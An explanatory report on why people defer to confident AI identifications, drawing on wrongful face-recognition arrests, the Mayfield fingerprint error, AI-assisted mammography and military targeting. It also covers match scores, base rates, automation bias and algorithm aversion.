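# Human deference to confident AI identifications in policing, radiology and military targeting

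## The human check and what it assumes

Police forces use software to recognise faces in surveillance footage, hospitals use it to spot possible cancers on X-rays, and armed forces use it to identify military vehicles in drone video. The software makes mistakes, so these organisations commonly ask a person to check its answer before anyone acts on it. Psychologists, doctors and lawyers have studied how well this works, because the people checking sometimes just accept the software's answer.

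The arrest of Robert Williams is an early example from policing. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The following March the Michigan State Police ran a dark, low-resolution still from the store's camera through a face search. They sent Detroit a lead based on an expired driver's licence photograph of Williams, a Black man who lived in a nearby suburb. A detective placed a photograph of Williams among five others and had a security contractor look at them. She had watched the footage but had not been in the store, and she picked Williams. On 9 January 2020 officers arrested him in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about thirty hours in custody, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2023) against the city by his lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the University of Michigan. Detroit settled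 in 2024 without admitting liability. When Williams held the surveillance pictures up to his face, an officer replied that the computer "must have gotten it wrong", according to Jones's *The Face of Criminality* (2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest. By 2026 Yu and Wessler, both of the ACLU, had counted fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States.

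An AI identification is software output about who or what something is, such as a face match, a suspected cancer or a military target. The operator is the person who receives it and decides whether to act on it. The human check, often called having a "human in the loop", is the step at which the operator should confirm or reject the identification. People who produce these outputs may avoid the word "identification". Jennifer Coulson, the state police examiner who ran the search in the Williams case, twice objected to the word in her testimony (*Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson*, 2023). She preferred "viable candidate", meaning someone whom police should investigate further. A viable candidate still counts as an AI identification, because the next person receives it as a possible answer to who the thief was. The case had three operators in a row: Coulson, the colleague who reviewed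 her work, and the detective in Detroit.

### How the output reaches the operator

A face search begins with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. Detroit sent three stills, and Coulson chose one and cropped out the bystanders. King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, written for Williams's side of the lawsuit, explains that the software then finds the face and turns it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares that template with the template of every photograph in the gallery, the stored set of images, and gives each pair a similarity score, the software's measure of how alike the two faces are. Michigan's gallery held about 49 million images, including photographs from arrests and from current and expired driver's licences. The highest-scoring images form the candidate list, with the highest score first.

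Michigan ran two algorithms from different companies, and each returned either 243 candidates or none. Both returned 243 for the Shinola still. Williams came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. A newer licence photograph of him was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. A search of the FBI's photographs returned no candidates.

Coulson's screen showed the score directly below each photograph. She testified that she could see the scores but did not look at them, because they were not what she was looking for. She would go down the list and compare eyes, nose, mouth, ears and facial hair with the probe, checking roughly the first 25 candidates for a sharp image and up to about 150 for a poor one. She then put forward one person or nobody. Her reviewer received a report with the probe and the licence photograph, but without the candidate lists or Coulson's notes on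 the features, and approved it within four minutes. Detroit received the same report, which gave the detective only one of the 486 photographs Coulson had started with, and no score or runner-up. The report also had a printed warning above the photograph that the document was not a positive identification and did not amount to probable cause, the legal threshold for an arrest.

In breast screening the operator is a radiologist, and the software can give its assessment before or after the radiologist has formed a view. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied both arrangements at twelve German sites. Each woman has four X-rays, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, they confer with a senior colleague and decide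 whether to recall the woman for further tests. Radiologists can choose to use the software, Vara MG, which tags the examinations it rates least suspicious as "normal" in the worklist. For those it rates most suspicious, it shows nothing at first. If the radiologist records one of these as unsuspicious, an alert marks the suspect region, and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert.

Other systems give a numerical score. Transpara, a commercial program, rates each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of screening examinations at each score, according to *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis*. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, the software also determined how many radiologists read each examination. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read those at low or intermediate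 risk and two read those at high risk. The viewing software may outline areas on the image and show a level of suspicion for them. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, let the radiologist accept or overrule all of this without giving a reason in the report.

Armed forces publish much less about their procedures, so this report can only sketch the third workflow. A decision-support system is military software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions for people to approve. It may draw on video, radar, intercepted signals and older intelligence records. It sorts what it finds into categories, such as a type of vehicle or building, and shows a staff member a proposed target and its location. Analysts may compare the proposal with other intelligence before a commander, often with legal advice, approves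 or refuses the strike.

The person can also decide before the system identifies a target. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes target-recognition software in development that lets operators define a set of targets and a "kill box", an area for attack. An operator who does this approves a category in advance and may never see the individual identification. United States policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase broad enough to cover both arrangements.

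### Errors of the software and errors of the operator

A false positive, usually called a false match in face recognition, is an identification of the wrong person or of something that is not there. The face search produced one when it ranked Williams among the most likely candidates for a theft he had nothing to do with. A false negative is a failure to identify something that is there. In the German study, the group with AI support included 260,739 women. The software tagged 20 of their examinations as normal, but doctors went on to find cancer in them.

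Operators make errors too. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, as the Detroit police did when they arrested Williams. An omission error is missing something because the automation did not flag it. The 20 German cancers would have become omission errors if both radiologists had relied on the tag and passed the images, but at least one reader in each pair did not. For more than half of the women in that group, however, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, so some of these cancers may have been found by a reader who never saw the tag. Operators can also reject a correct output.

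The human check is meant to keep the software's error from becoming the operator's. The consequences of a failed check depend on what happens next. Radiologists in the German study saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other 337 recalls were commission errors in the strict sense if the alert was wrong, and they probably caused considerable worry. But a recall is a further test, which can show that the alert was mistaken. An arrest deprives someone of liberty immediately, and an air strike cannot be reversed.

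### The argument for the human check

Organisations rely on a person's approval to make an AI identification safe, but they seldom explain why it should. After the Williams case, the Detroit police told NPR that they used face recognition only to generate leads (WGCU, 2020). Schiaffino and colleagues likewise call AI in breast imaging an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may always overrule.

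There is evidence that people and software can do better together than either does alone. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a German study of more than a million mammograms in which the software alone was less accurate than unaided radiologists. When the software handled the clear cases and referred the uncertain ones to radiologists, the combination did better than radiologists alone. They also show two patients whose images fourteen radiologists read with and without AI. With the software, the number who would have recalled a woman with cancer rose from four to eleven, and the number who would have recalled a woman without cancer fell from twelve to seven. Two illustrative cases are weak evidence of the average effect, and some radiologists still made the wrong decision about each woman even with the software.

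Kahn is harsher about the military version of the check, writing that the human in the loop "engenders a false sense of security" because placing a person in front of a machine does not remove the risk. Proponents can accept this, since their argument depends on what the person does. Listing what the person must do makes that argument easier to assess.

"Safe" can only mean that wrong identifications seldom lead to action. Suppose that a share *e* of the software's identifications is wrong and that operators stop a share *c* of the wrong ones. Operators then act wrongly on *e* × (1 − *c*) of all identifications. If one in twenty is wrong and operators catch four out of five of those, one identification in a hundred leads to a mistaken action. If they catch none, the check has added nothing except a signature. The case for the human check is a case for expecting *c* to be high, and it has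 five premises:

1. The operator understands what the output claims. A detective has to know that a candidate is someone whose photograph resembles the probe, by the software's measure. A radiologist has to know what a "normal" tag or a score of 10 stands for, and an officer has to know whether a proposed target rests on last night's video or on an old database entry.

2. The operator can judge the matter unaided. With the software switched off, this person could tell whether two photographs show the same man, whether a shadow is a tumour, or whether a building has a military use. A check by someone who judges worse than the machine may do harm. Kahn gives an example from flying: the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

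3. The operator uses that judgement after seeing the output. Having a skill and exercising it are different things, and automation bias, the tendency to take an automated output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence, is the usual name for the gap between them.

4. The operator meets evidence that could contradict the output. This might be an alibi, an earlier mammogram for comparison, or recent surveillance of a building. What matters is that it would probably look different if the identification were wrong.

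5. The operator has the time, information and authority to refuse. Information here includes how the output came about and what the software left out, which an operator may need in order to defend a refusal to colleagues. Authority is a separate matter from insight. The officers who realised that Williams was not the man in the pictures told him, by his account, that they had no power to release him.

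If all five assumptions hold, an operator who receives a wrong identification will usually recognise and stop it. Much of the argument's appeal is that none of the five concerns the software's accuracy, so an organisation can buy an imperfect system and count on its staff to catch the errors.

The argument fails if any one premise fails, however well the others hold. A skilled analyst with plenty of time who sees only material that agrees with the software will approve its mistake even after careful review. An officer who spots the mistake but has no authority to stop the operation will watch it go ahead. If each of the five premises held independently in 90% of cases, all five would hold together in only about 59%. (The 90% figure is invented, and in practice the premises are unlikely to be independent, since a rushed operator will probably also look at less evidence.) When a premise fails,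 the identification may still be correct, and an operator may still catch an error by luck, but there is no longer a reason to treat the operator's approval as a safeguard. Whether a premise holds can vary between police departments, or between a blurred photograph and a sharp one.

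## What a match score says and what it does not

The case for a human check assumes that the operator understands what the software's output means. A face search often returns a number that measures resemblance, but people easily mistake it for the chance that the software has found the right person. Judging whether a similar face belongs to the same person requires facts about the case that the software does not have.

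### From a photograph to a score

The template is a vector, an ordered list of usually several hundred numbers. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable values, produces it from the photograph. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Training adjusts the values to raise the similarity score when both photographs show the same person and to lower it when they show different people. After enough training, the network can also compare people who were not in the training photographs.

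One common way to compare two vectors, *a* and *b*, is to take the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

Suppose each template had only two numbers. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction, and their similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. A score of 0.93 on this scale would correspond to an angle of about 22 degrees, not a probability.

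Companies choose their own formulas and scales, so a score means little without the name of the product. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) gives the scores of four algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests this software. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, a larger number than Paravision's, but on NEC's scale about one in 500 pairs of different people would score that high. Another 2014 product gave 2521, a score that nearly half of all pairs of different people would reach.

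The system's owner turns a score into a yes or no by setting a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so the choice of threshold depends on which error the owner minds more.

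Some products express the threshold as a percentage, which is easy to misread. The ACLU once ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition at its default resemblance threshold of 80%, and the software matched 28 of them to arrest photographs of other people. Amazon replied that 80% suited tasks like finding celebrities on social media and that it recommended a resemblance threshold of 99% for police work, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

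Police often search without a threshold, a method Grother calls "investigation". The search then returns a fixed number of candidates, even when the person in the probe image has never been in the gallery. The alternative, which he calls "lights out" identification, returns only candidates above a threshold and may return nobody.

### Why a score is not a probability

A false match rate is much more informative than a raw score, but it is still not what a detective needs. It is the chance that two different people would score this high. The detective wants to know the chance that two people who score this high are the same person. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects the two:

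odds of identity after the search = odds before the search × (chance of such a score if they are the same person ÷ chance of such a score if they are different people)

Good software can make the fraction in brackets very large. But the odds before the search depend on how many people the software compared and whether the culprit was among them, and those odds are tiny for any one photograph in a gallery of millions. Other evidence also matters, so a match with the same score is more likely to be correct if the candidate works in the shop than if he lives in another state.

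A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. When a calibrated face search reports 93% confidence, it has found the right person in about 93 of every 100 cases. Checking this requires many past searches with known answers, made with similar images and a similar gallery. The Federation of American Scientists warns that the confidence levels some systems return may not correspond to the true probability that a match is right.

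A raw similarity score measures how alike two images are, not how often the system is right. When somebody adds a percent sign and passes it on, it becomes a badly calibrated probability. A developer could convert scores into calibrated probabilities for one setting, such as comparing sharp images against 100,000 custody photographs. The conversion would become inaccurate if a police force moved to a larger gallery or began to submit stills from shop cameras.

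### How a larger gallery returns more innocent people

Each photograph added to the gallery is another chance for an innocent person to reach the match threshold. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* people, a search will return an average of about *f* × *N* innocent people. The number of correct matches cannot grow in proportion to *N*, because there is only one culprit.

Suppose the false match rate is one in a million, and there is a 45% chance that the culprit is in the gallery and that the software finds him.

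| People in the gallery | Innocent matches per search | True matches per search | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.45 | 4% |

The software, threshold and photograph are the same in each row, but a match with the same score is probably right in the smallest gallery and almost certainly wrong in the largest.

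The example slightly understates how well large galleries perform, because they are more likely to contain the culprit. But even if the 10-million gallery always contained him and the software always found him, only one match in eleven would be right. Looking only at the top match helps more, since a true match tends to score higher than the lookalikes. However, the culprit is found in only 45% of the searches, so the top match could not be right more often than that. The calculation also treats all innocent people as equally likely to match, though a brother or identical twin of the culprit is far more likely to match than a stranger.

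The innocent people whom a search returns are those in the gallery who look most like the culprit, by the software's measure. A person who then compares the pictures has to distinguish the culprit from someone the software picked for looking similar, and a witness who sees a lineup built on the search result has the same problem.

### Brandon Mayfield

The best-documented example of this is a fingerprint case. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to the FBI, where an examiner marked features of the print and searched a database of prints from tens of millions of people. The computer returned twenty candidates, and the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, who had served in the US Army.

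The examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed. On 13 April the Spanish police told the FBI that their comparison was negative. The FBI kept to its conclusion and sent an examiner to Madrid to explain it. Investigators had found no record of recent foreign travel by Mayfield, but agents arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, someone the authorities may hold to secure testimony. On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left custody the next day, after two weeks, and the FBI soon withdrew the identification and apologised.

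*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (US Department of Justice, Office of the Inspector General, 2006) found that the two prints were unusually similar, with as many as ten points in agreement, and that this similarity had misled the examiners. It connected the similarity to the search itself, because a program that looks through an enormous database for the closest prints is likely to find a very close one from the wrong person. Examiners who had learned by comparing a print with those of a few suspects would seldom have seen such a resemblance.

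The Inspector General also criticised the examiners for what they did after finding the real similarities. They began to see further features in the blurred Spanish print that they had already seen in Mayfield's, and they explained away a part that did not fit by supposing it came from a separate touch. The examiners did not know at first that Mayfield was a Muslim, but the Inspector General thought Mayfield's religion probably contributed later to their failure to reconsider.

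The FBI had described the match as a 100% identification. A single mistake cannot establish how well calibrated a group of examiners is, but a claim of 100% allows for no mistakes. The number reflected how alike the prints looked to the examiners and did not account for the millions of people whose prints the computer had searched to find Mayfield.

### Robert Dillon

Twenty years later, the police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, received a percentage from a face search. Most of what follows comes from the complaint that Robert Dillon's lawyers at the ACLU filed in July 2026. The complaint is one side's account, though it quotes the investigator's notes and the arrest warrant.

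On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him, and asked again after she refused. The next morning an officer viewed the surveillance footage and photographed the computer screen with his phone. In the pictures the man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The lead investigator sent other agencies images that the lawyers believe were these phone pictures. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run them through a face recognition program. The investigator recorded the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber of about fifty who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

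If the 93% figure came from the software, it measured how close two templates were on that product's scale, not the chance that Dillon was the man in the restaurant. To estimate that chance, the investigator would have needed to know the false match rate at that score for images of this quality, the size of the gallery, and how likely it was that the culprit was in it. The other candidates' scores would also have helped, because a 93 means less if the next five people scored 92. The lawyers believe the sergeant sent none of this information, and they found no sign that the investigator asked for it.

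It is not certain which product generated the number. In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* attributed the match to the statewide system run by the Pinellas County sheriff, but the July complaint no longer lists that sheriff's office as a defendant. The Pinellas system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. At the illustrative rate of one in a million, searching that many images would return about 38 false matches.

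The police also had independent evidence against the match. In November, the restaurant's manager had told the investigator that the suspect was a regular customer whom she had seen several times. Dillon lived five hours away and was unlikely to be a regular, so her remark should have sharply lowered even a true probability of 93%. When the investigator telephoned Dillon on the day the search result arrived, Dillon said that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The investigator could have looked for the scar in the footage. In January, an analyst checked the county's licence plate readers and found no record of Dillon's two vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was much weaker evidence than the manager's remark, since such cameras miss many roads and Dillon could have travelled in another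 car.

In January the manager also picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup built on the search result. The investigator applied for a warrant at the end of July 2024. His application repeated the 93% figure and left out the plate search, the telephone call, Dillon's distance from the restaurant and the manager's description of the suspect as a regular. A judge signed the warrant, and on 26 August a deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months after the arrest. By June 2026 the ACLU had counted fifteen such arrests, including his.

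The Pinellas sheriff's office denied any fault and blamed the officer who had treated a search result as grounds for an arrest. It told ABC News that its training describes face recognition as an investigative tool only and that results "are never 'matches'" (*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest*, 2026). The office was right about what a search result is, but the investigator in Jacksonville Beach had received the word "match" and a percentage from a police sergeant, and the lawyers say no warning came with them.

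### How accurate the software is now

A defender of face recognition could fairly object that these two cases are weak evidence about current software. One was a fingerprint search from 2004, and the other probably began with a photograph of a screen. The leading algorithms are now very accurate on good images. In a NIST test from early 2025, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm searched 1.6 million arrest photographs for a match to another arrest photograph. It returned a wrong person in about one search in 300 and missed the right one in about one in 2,000. In March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing two arrest photographs missed one true match in 500 at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

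Galleries can be larger still. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, reports that it came first in NIST's latest searches of arrest photographs, including a search of 12 million identities. It also reports cutting its errors on border images by more than 40% since 2025. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with earlier and later pictures of himself. Recent algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when he searched with a 2014 photograph in full profile.

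These results greatly change the illustrative calculation. One wrong person in 300 searches of 1.6 million photographs is roughly one false match in 500 million comparisons. If that rate held in a gallery of 10 million, a search would return on average about 0.02 false matches and 0.45 true ones. About 96% of matches would then be right, and the size of the gallery would hardly matter.

Whether police get anything like that rate depends mostly on the photograph. NIST's low error rates came mainly from excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, according to its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020). The algorithm that did best on arrest photographs missed about one true match in 30 when it compared self-service kiosk pictures with a gallery of visa photographs, the Federation of American Scientists notes. Surveillance stills are even worse. Nobody has a large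 collection of them with known identities, so nobody can give a reliable error rate for the images that detectives most often submit. The Federation thinks that poor conditions may raise errors by "many orders of magnitude" over tightly controlled comparisons. If false matches rose about 500-fold, which is less than three orders of magnitude, the rate would return to the one in a million of the example.

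Poor images sometimes produce low scores, which is the safer way for the software to fail. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a person had to decide. But Grother shows that poor images can also raise the scores of strangers. In one of his examples, a face measuring 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score against a picture of somebody else. Turning the head away from the camera increased both false matches and missed matches. A high score from a grainy picture therefore deserves less trust than the same score from a sharp one.

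Grother also lists the conditions for a face search to succeed every time. The police must use a recent leading algorithm, the gallery must contain a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the image must be unmanipulated and of reasonably good quality. He adds exceptions for twins, partly covered faces and differences between demographic groups. A police force can control the age of its software, though an old contract may leave it with algorithms like the two from 2014 that failed on the Lennon photographs. It usually cannot know whether the culprit is in the gallery, and if he is not, every candidate is innocent, however good the algorithm is.

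Error rates also differ between groups of people. NIST finds small differences in how often algorithms miss a true match and much larger differences in how often they accept a false match. Among the ten best-performing algorithms, the false match rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Women had 4.6 times the rate of men, and people over 65 had 2.9 times the rate of people aged 20 to 35. The top algorithm in March 2025 had false match rates ranging from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

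The most extreme ratios are uncertain because they rest on less data. Mislabelled photographs and different cameras may account for some of the gap between countries. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that his company sees a difference between racial groups of about 1.5 times in practice. The size of the difference affects how likely a match is to be right. In the illustrative example, 82% of matches from a gallery of 100,000 were right. If everyone in that gallery belonged to a group with a higher false match rate, then with the same threshold and the same score, 75% of matches would be right at 1.5 times the rate, but only 16% at 23 times.

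The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, made a similar finding when it tested the face search that police use every day on custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said in a statement that, in some circumstances, the tool was more likely to match Black and Asian people wrongly than white people, and that police had deployed it without adequate safeguards. The commissioners knew of no one it had harmed, but attributed this more to luck than design. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by the solicitor Iain Gould, quotes the statement and Home Office figures from December 2025 for searches of this type. In those figures, the false positive rate was 5.3% for Asian men and 0% for white men, and 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 41 to 76.

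Gould's client, Choudhury, is a young Asian man from Southampton. Police arrested him for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, after a search matched a still of the burglar to a custody photograph more than four years old. The photograph was in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Choudhury spent almost ten hours in custody before the officers who came to interview him saw that he was not the man in the still. One case cannot establish that the demographic gap caused the false match, and Gould puts much of the blame on officers who overlooked clear differences between the two faces.

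## Deference, complacency, anchoring and justified reliance

An officer can accept a wrong match from a face search for several reasons. He may not have looked at the surveillance still. He may have compared the two faces and explained away the differences. Or he may have decided that the software was better at matching faces than he was and that he should follow it. All three can lead to the same wrongful arrest, but a reminder to look carefully would mainly help the officer who had not looked.

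Deferring to an AI identification means adopting it because the software produced it. Whether that is a mistake depends on how good the software is and on what else the operator could have found out.

### Automation bias and related terms

Psychologists did much of the early work on this problem in aircraft cockpits. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as a mental shortcut, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". On this definition, a wrong decision counts only if the operator let the machine's answer replace that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias more loosely, as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. That also covers an operator who looks at the contrary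 evidence but gives it too little weight.

Complacency is a failure to monitor. A complacent operator stops checking the instruments, or checks them too rarely to have much chance of noticing a problem. This can go on for hours without a mistake if the system works properly. In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from the automated one. They may also look straight at an instrument that contradicts the machine without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

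Anchoring happens when someone shifts a first judgement too far towards a figure they have been shown. Suppose a pathologist thinks that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees the software's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. Her final estimate draws on both her own judgement and the software's. This may be sensible, because averaging two independent estimates often reduces the error.

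Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, or to see such evidence where there is none. The FBI examiners in the Mayfield case did this when they reinterpreted the blurred Madrid print to fit Mayfield's. They studied the prints at length, so their mistake was not automation bias in the strict sense.

Reliance is justified when the operator has good reason to think the system will do better than they would, and cannot easily get evidence that would improve on its output. The Navy's hands-off catapult launch is a clear case. The flight manual Kahn quotes also tells pilots to monitor the launch closely, so they rely on the computer without becoming complacent.

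Someone who knows only that an operator accepted an output cannot tell which of these happened. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) similarly argue that the common term "over-reliance" may misdescribe why people make these errors, and that organisations may then choose training or new procedures that do not address all the causes.

### The cockpit experiments

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alert system falsely reported a fire during the flight, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. The magazine suggests that self-doubt may explain this as well as misplaced faith in the computer does. A pilot who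 has not been following events closely may assume that he missed something before he suspects the computer. A pilot might also reasonably prefer a needless shutdown to an unattended fire, though he could have checked the other indicators first.

A laboratory experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, is more informative because it had a comparison group. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and a map and had to press a button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

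Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

Excessive trust does not easily explain these errors, because the students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students estimated both figures at about 82%. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

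The attention account explains the result better, since the joystick task needed constant attention, which left less for the gauges. But students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, so it is unclear how they used the attention they saved.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member to watch for events made no significant difference, nor did putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they must verify every one. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors made fewer commission errors, but they still followed an average of 2.59 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than airline crews, but Skitka says that automation bias also persisted in a parallel study with pairs of pilots.

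### How to measure deference

Some cases would fool people even without software, so it is not enough to count the wrong decisions that agree with it. The right comparison is with people who judge the same cases and receive no advice:

effect of wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate with no advice

If 30% of officers pick the wrong man when the software suggests him, and 20% pick him when it suggests nobody, the suggestion accounts for ten of the 30 percentage points.

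When Skitka's aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid erred 41% of the time and students without it erred 3% of the time. At the six events where the aid gave wrong instructions, students with it erred 65% of the time. The totals in the report imply that students without the aid made almost no errors at those six events, so the aid caused nearly all of the 65% error rate.

Even so, the aid did more good than harm. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid added about eleven correct responses per student at the 88 events it handled properly, and led to about six fewer at the other twelve. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, they would have been better off without it only if it failed at more than about one event in five. A system can therefore be useful even if people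 often defer to its wrong outputs, as long as those outputs are rare and no single one is disastrous.

Medical researchers often count "negative consultations", in which a doctor who was right at first changes to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. An answer was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI.

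That 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those for which the software was right, so the rate among wrong outputs must be higher. But experts also change their minds between sessions without any advice, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 7% may have other causes.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

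weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight ranges from 0, when the person keeps their first estimate, to 1, when they adopt the advice. The pathologist who went from 20% to 30% after seeing the software's 40% gave it a weight of 0.5. In the experiment, the software's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate, and its influence grew under time pressure. Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the software.

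Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight near one half would generally be rational for well-intentioned, independent advice, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. The weight alone therefore doesn't show bias. Whether the experts moved too far depends on how good the software was on each image, and the software made substantial errors on about half of them.

### What makes an output look authoritative

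One reason people defer to a system is that it has been right before. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who checks a system that is right 95 times in 100 will usually find the check unnecessary and may stop checking.

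Institutional endorsement can also affect deference. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when the adviser was described as still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The descriptions of testing had little effect on a comparison group of 702 university-educated young people from nine countries.

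Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, and testing is ordinarily a good reason to trust a system. But the experimenters had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description of the system's testing could not help anyone decide which advice to follow. The result shows that a few words about testing can sway trained people when the case gives them no new reason to change their minds.

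The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI if a correction took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably.

Numerical precision probably also adds authority. The investigator in the Dillon case cited the figure of 93% in his warrant application, and "looks similar" would have been harder to present as evidence. But one case is not enough to separate the effect of the number from that of the word "match" or of the police sergeant who supplied the result. Fluent wording may also add authority. Rosbach and colleagues warn that chatbots with a humanlike style can lead people to trust them inappropriately, though their experiment used numerical estimates and did not test this.

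### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject or discount a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people were especially reluctant to use a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

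In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. This is useful when the algorithm is good, but it also means an organisation could make staff more willing to accept a system by giving them a small, largely symbolic power to adjust it.

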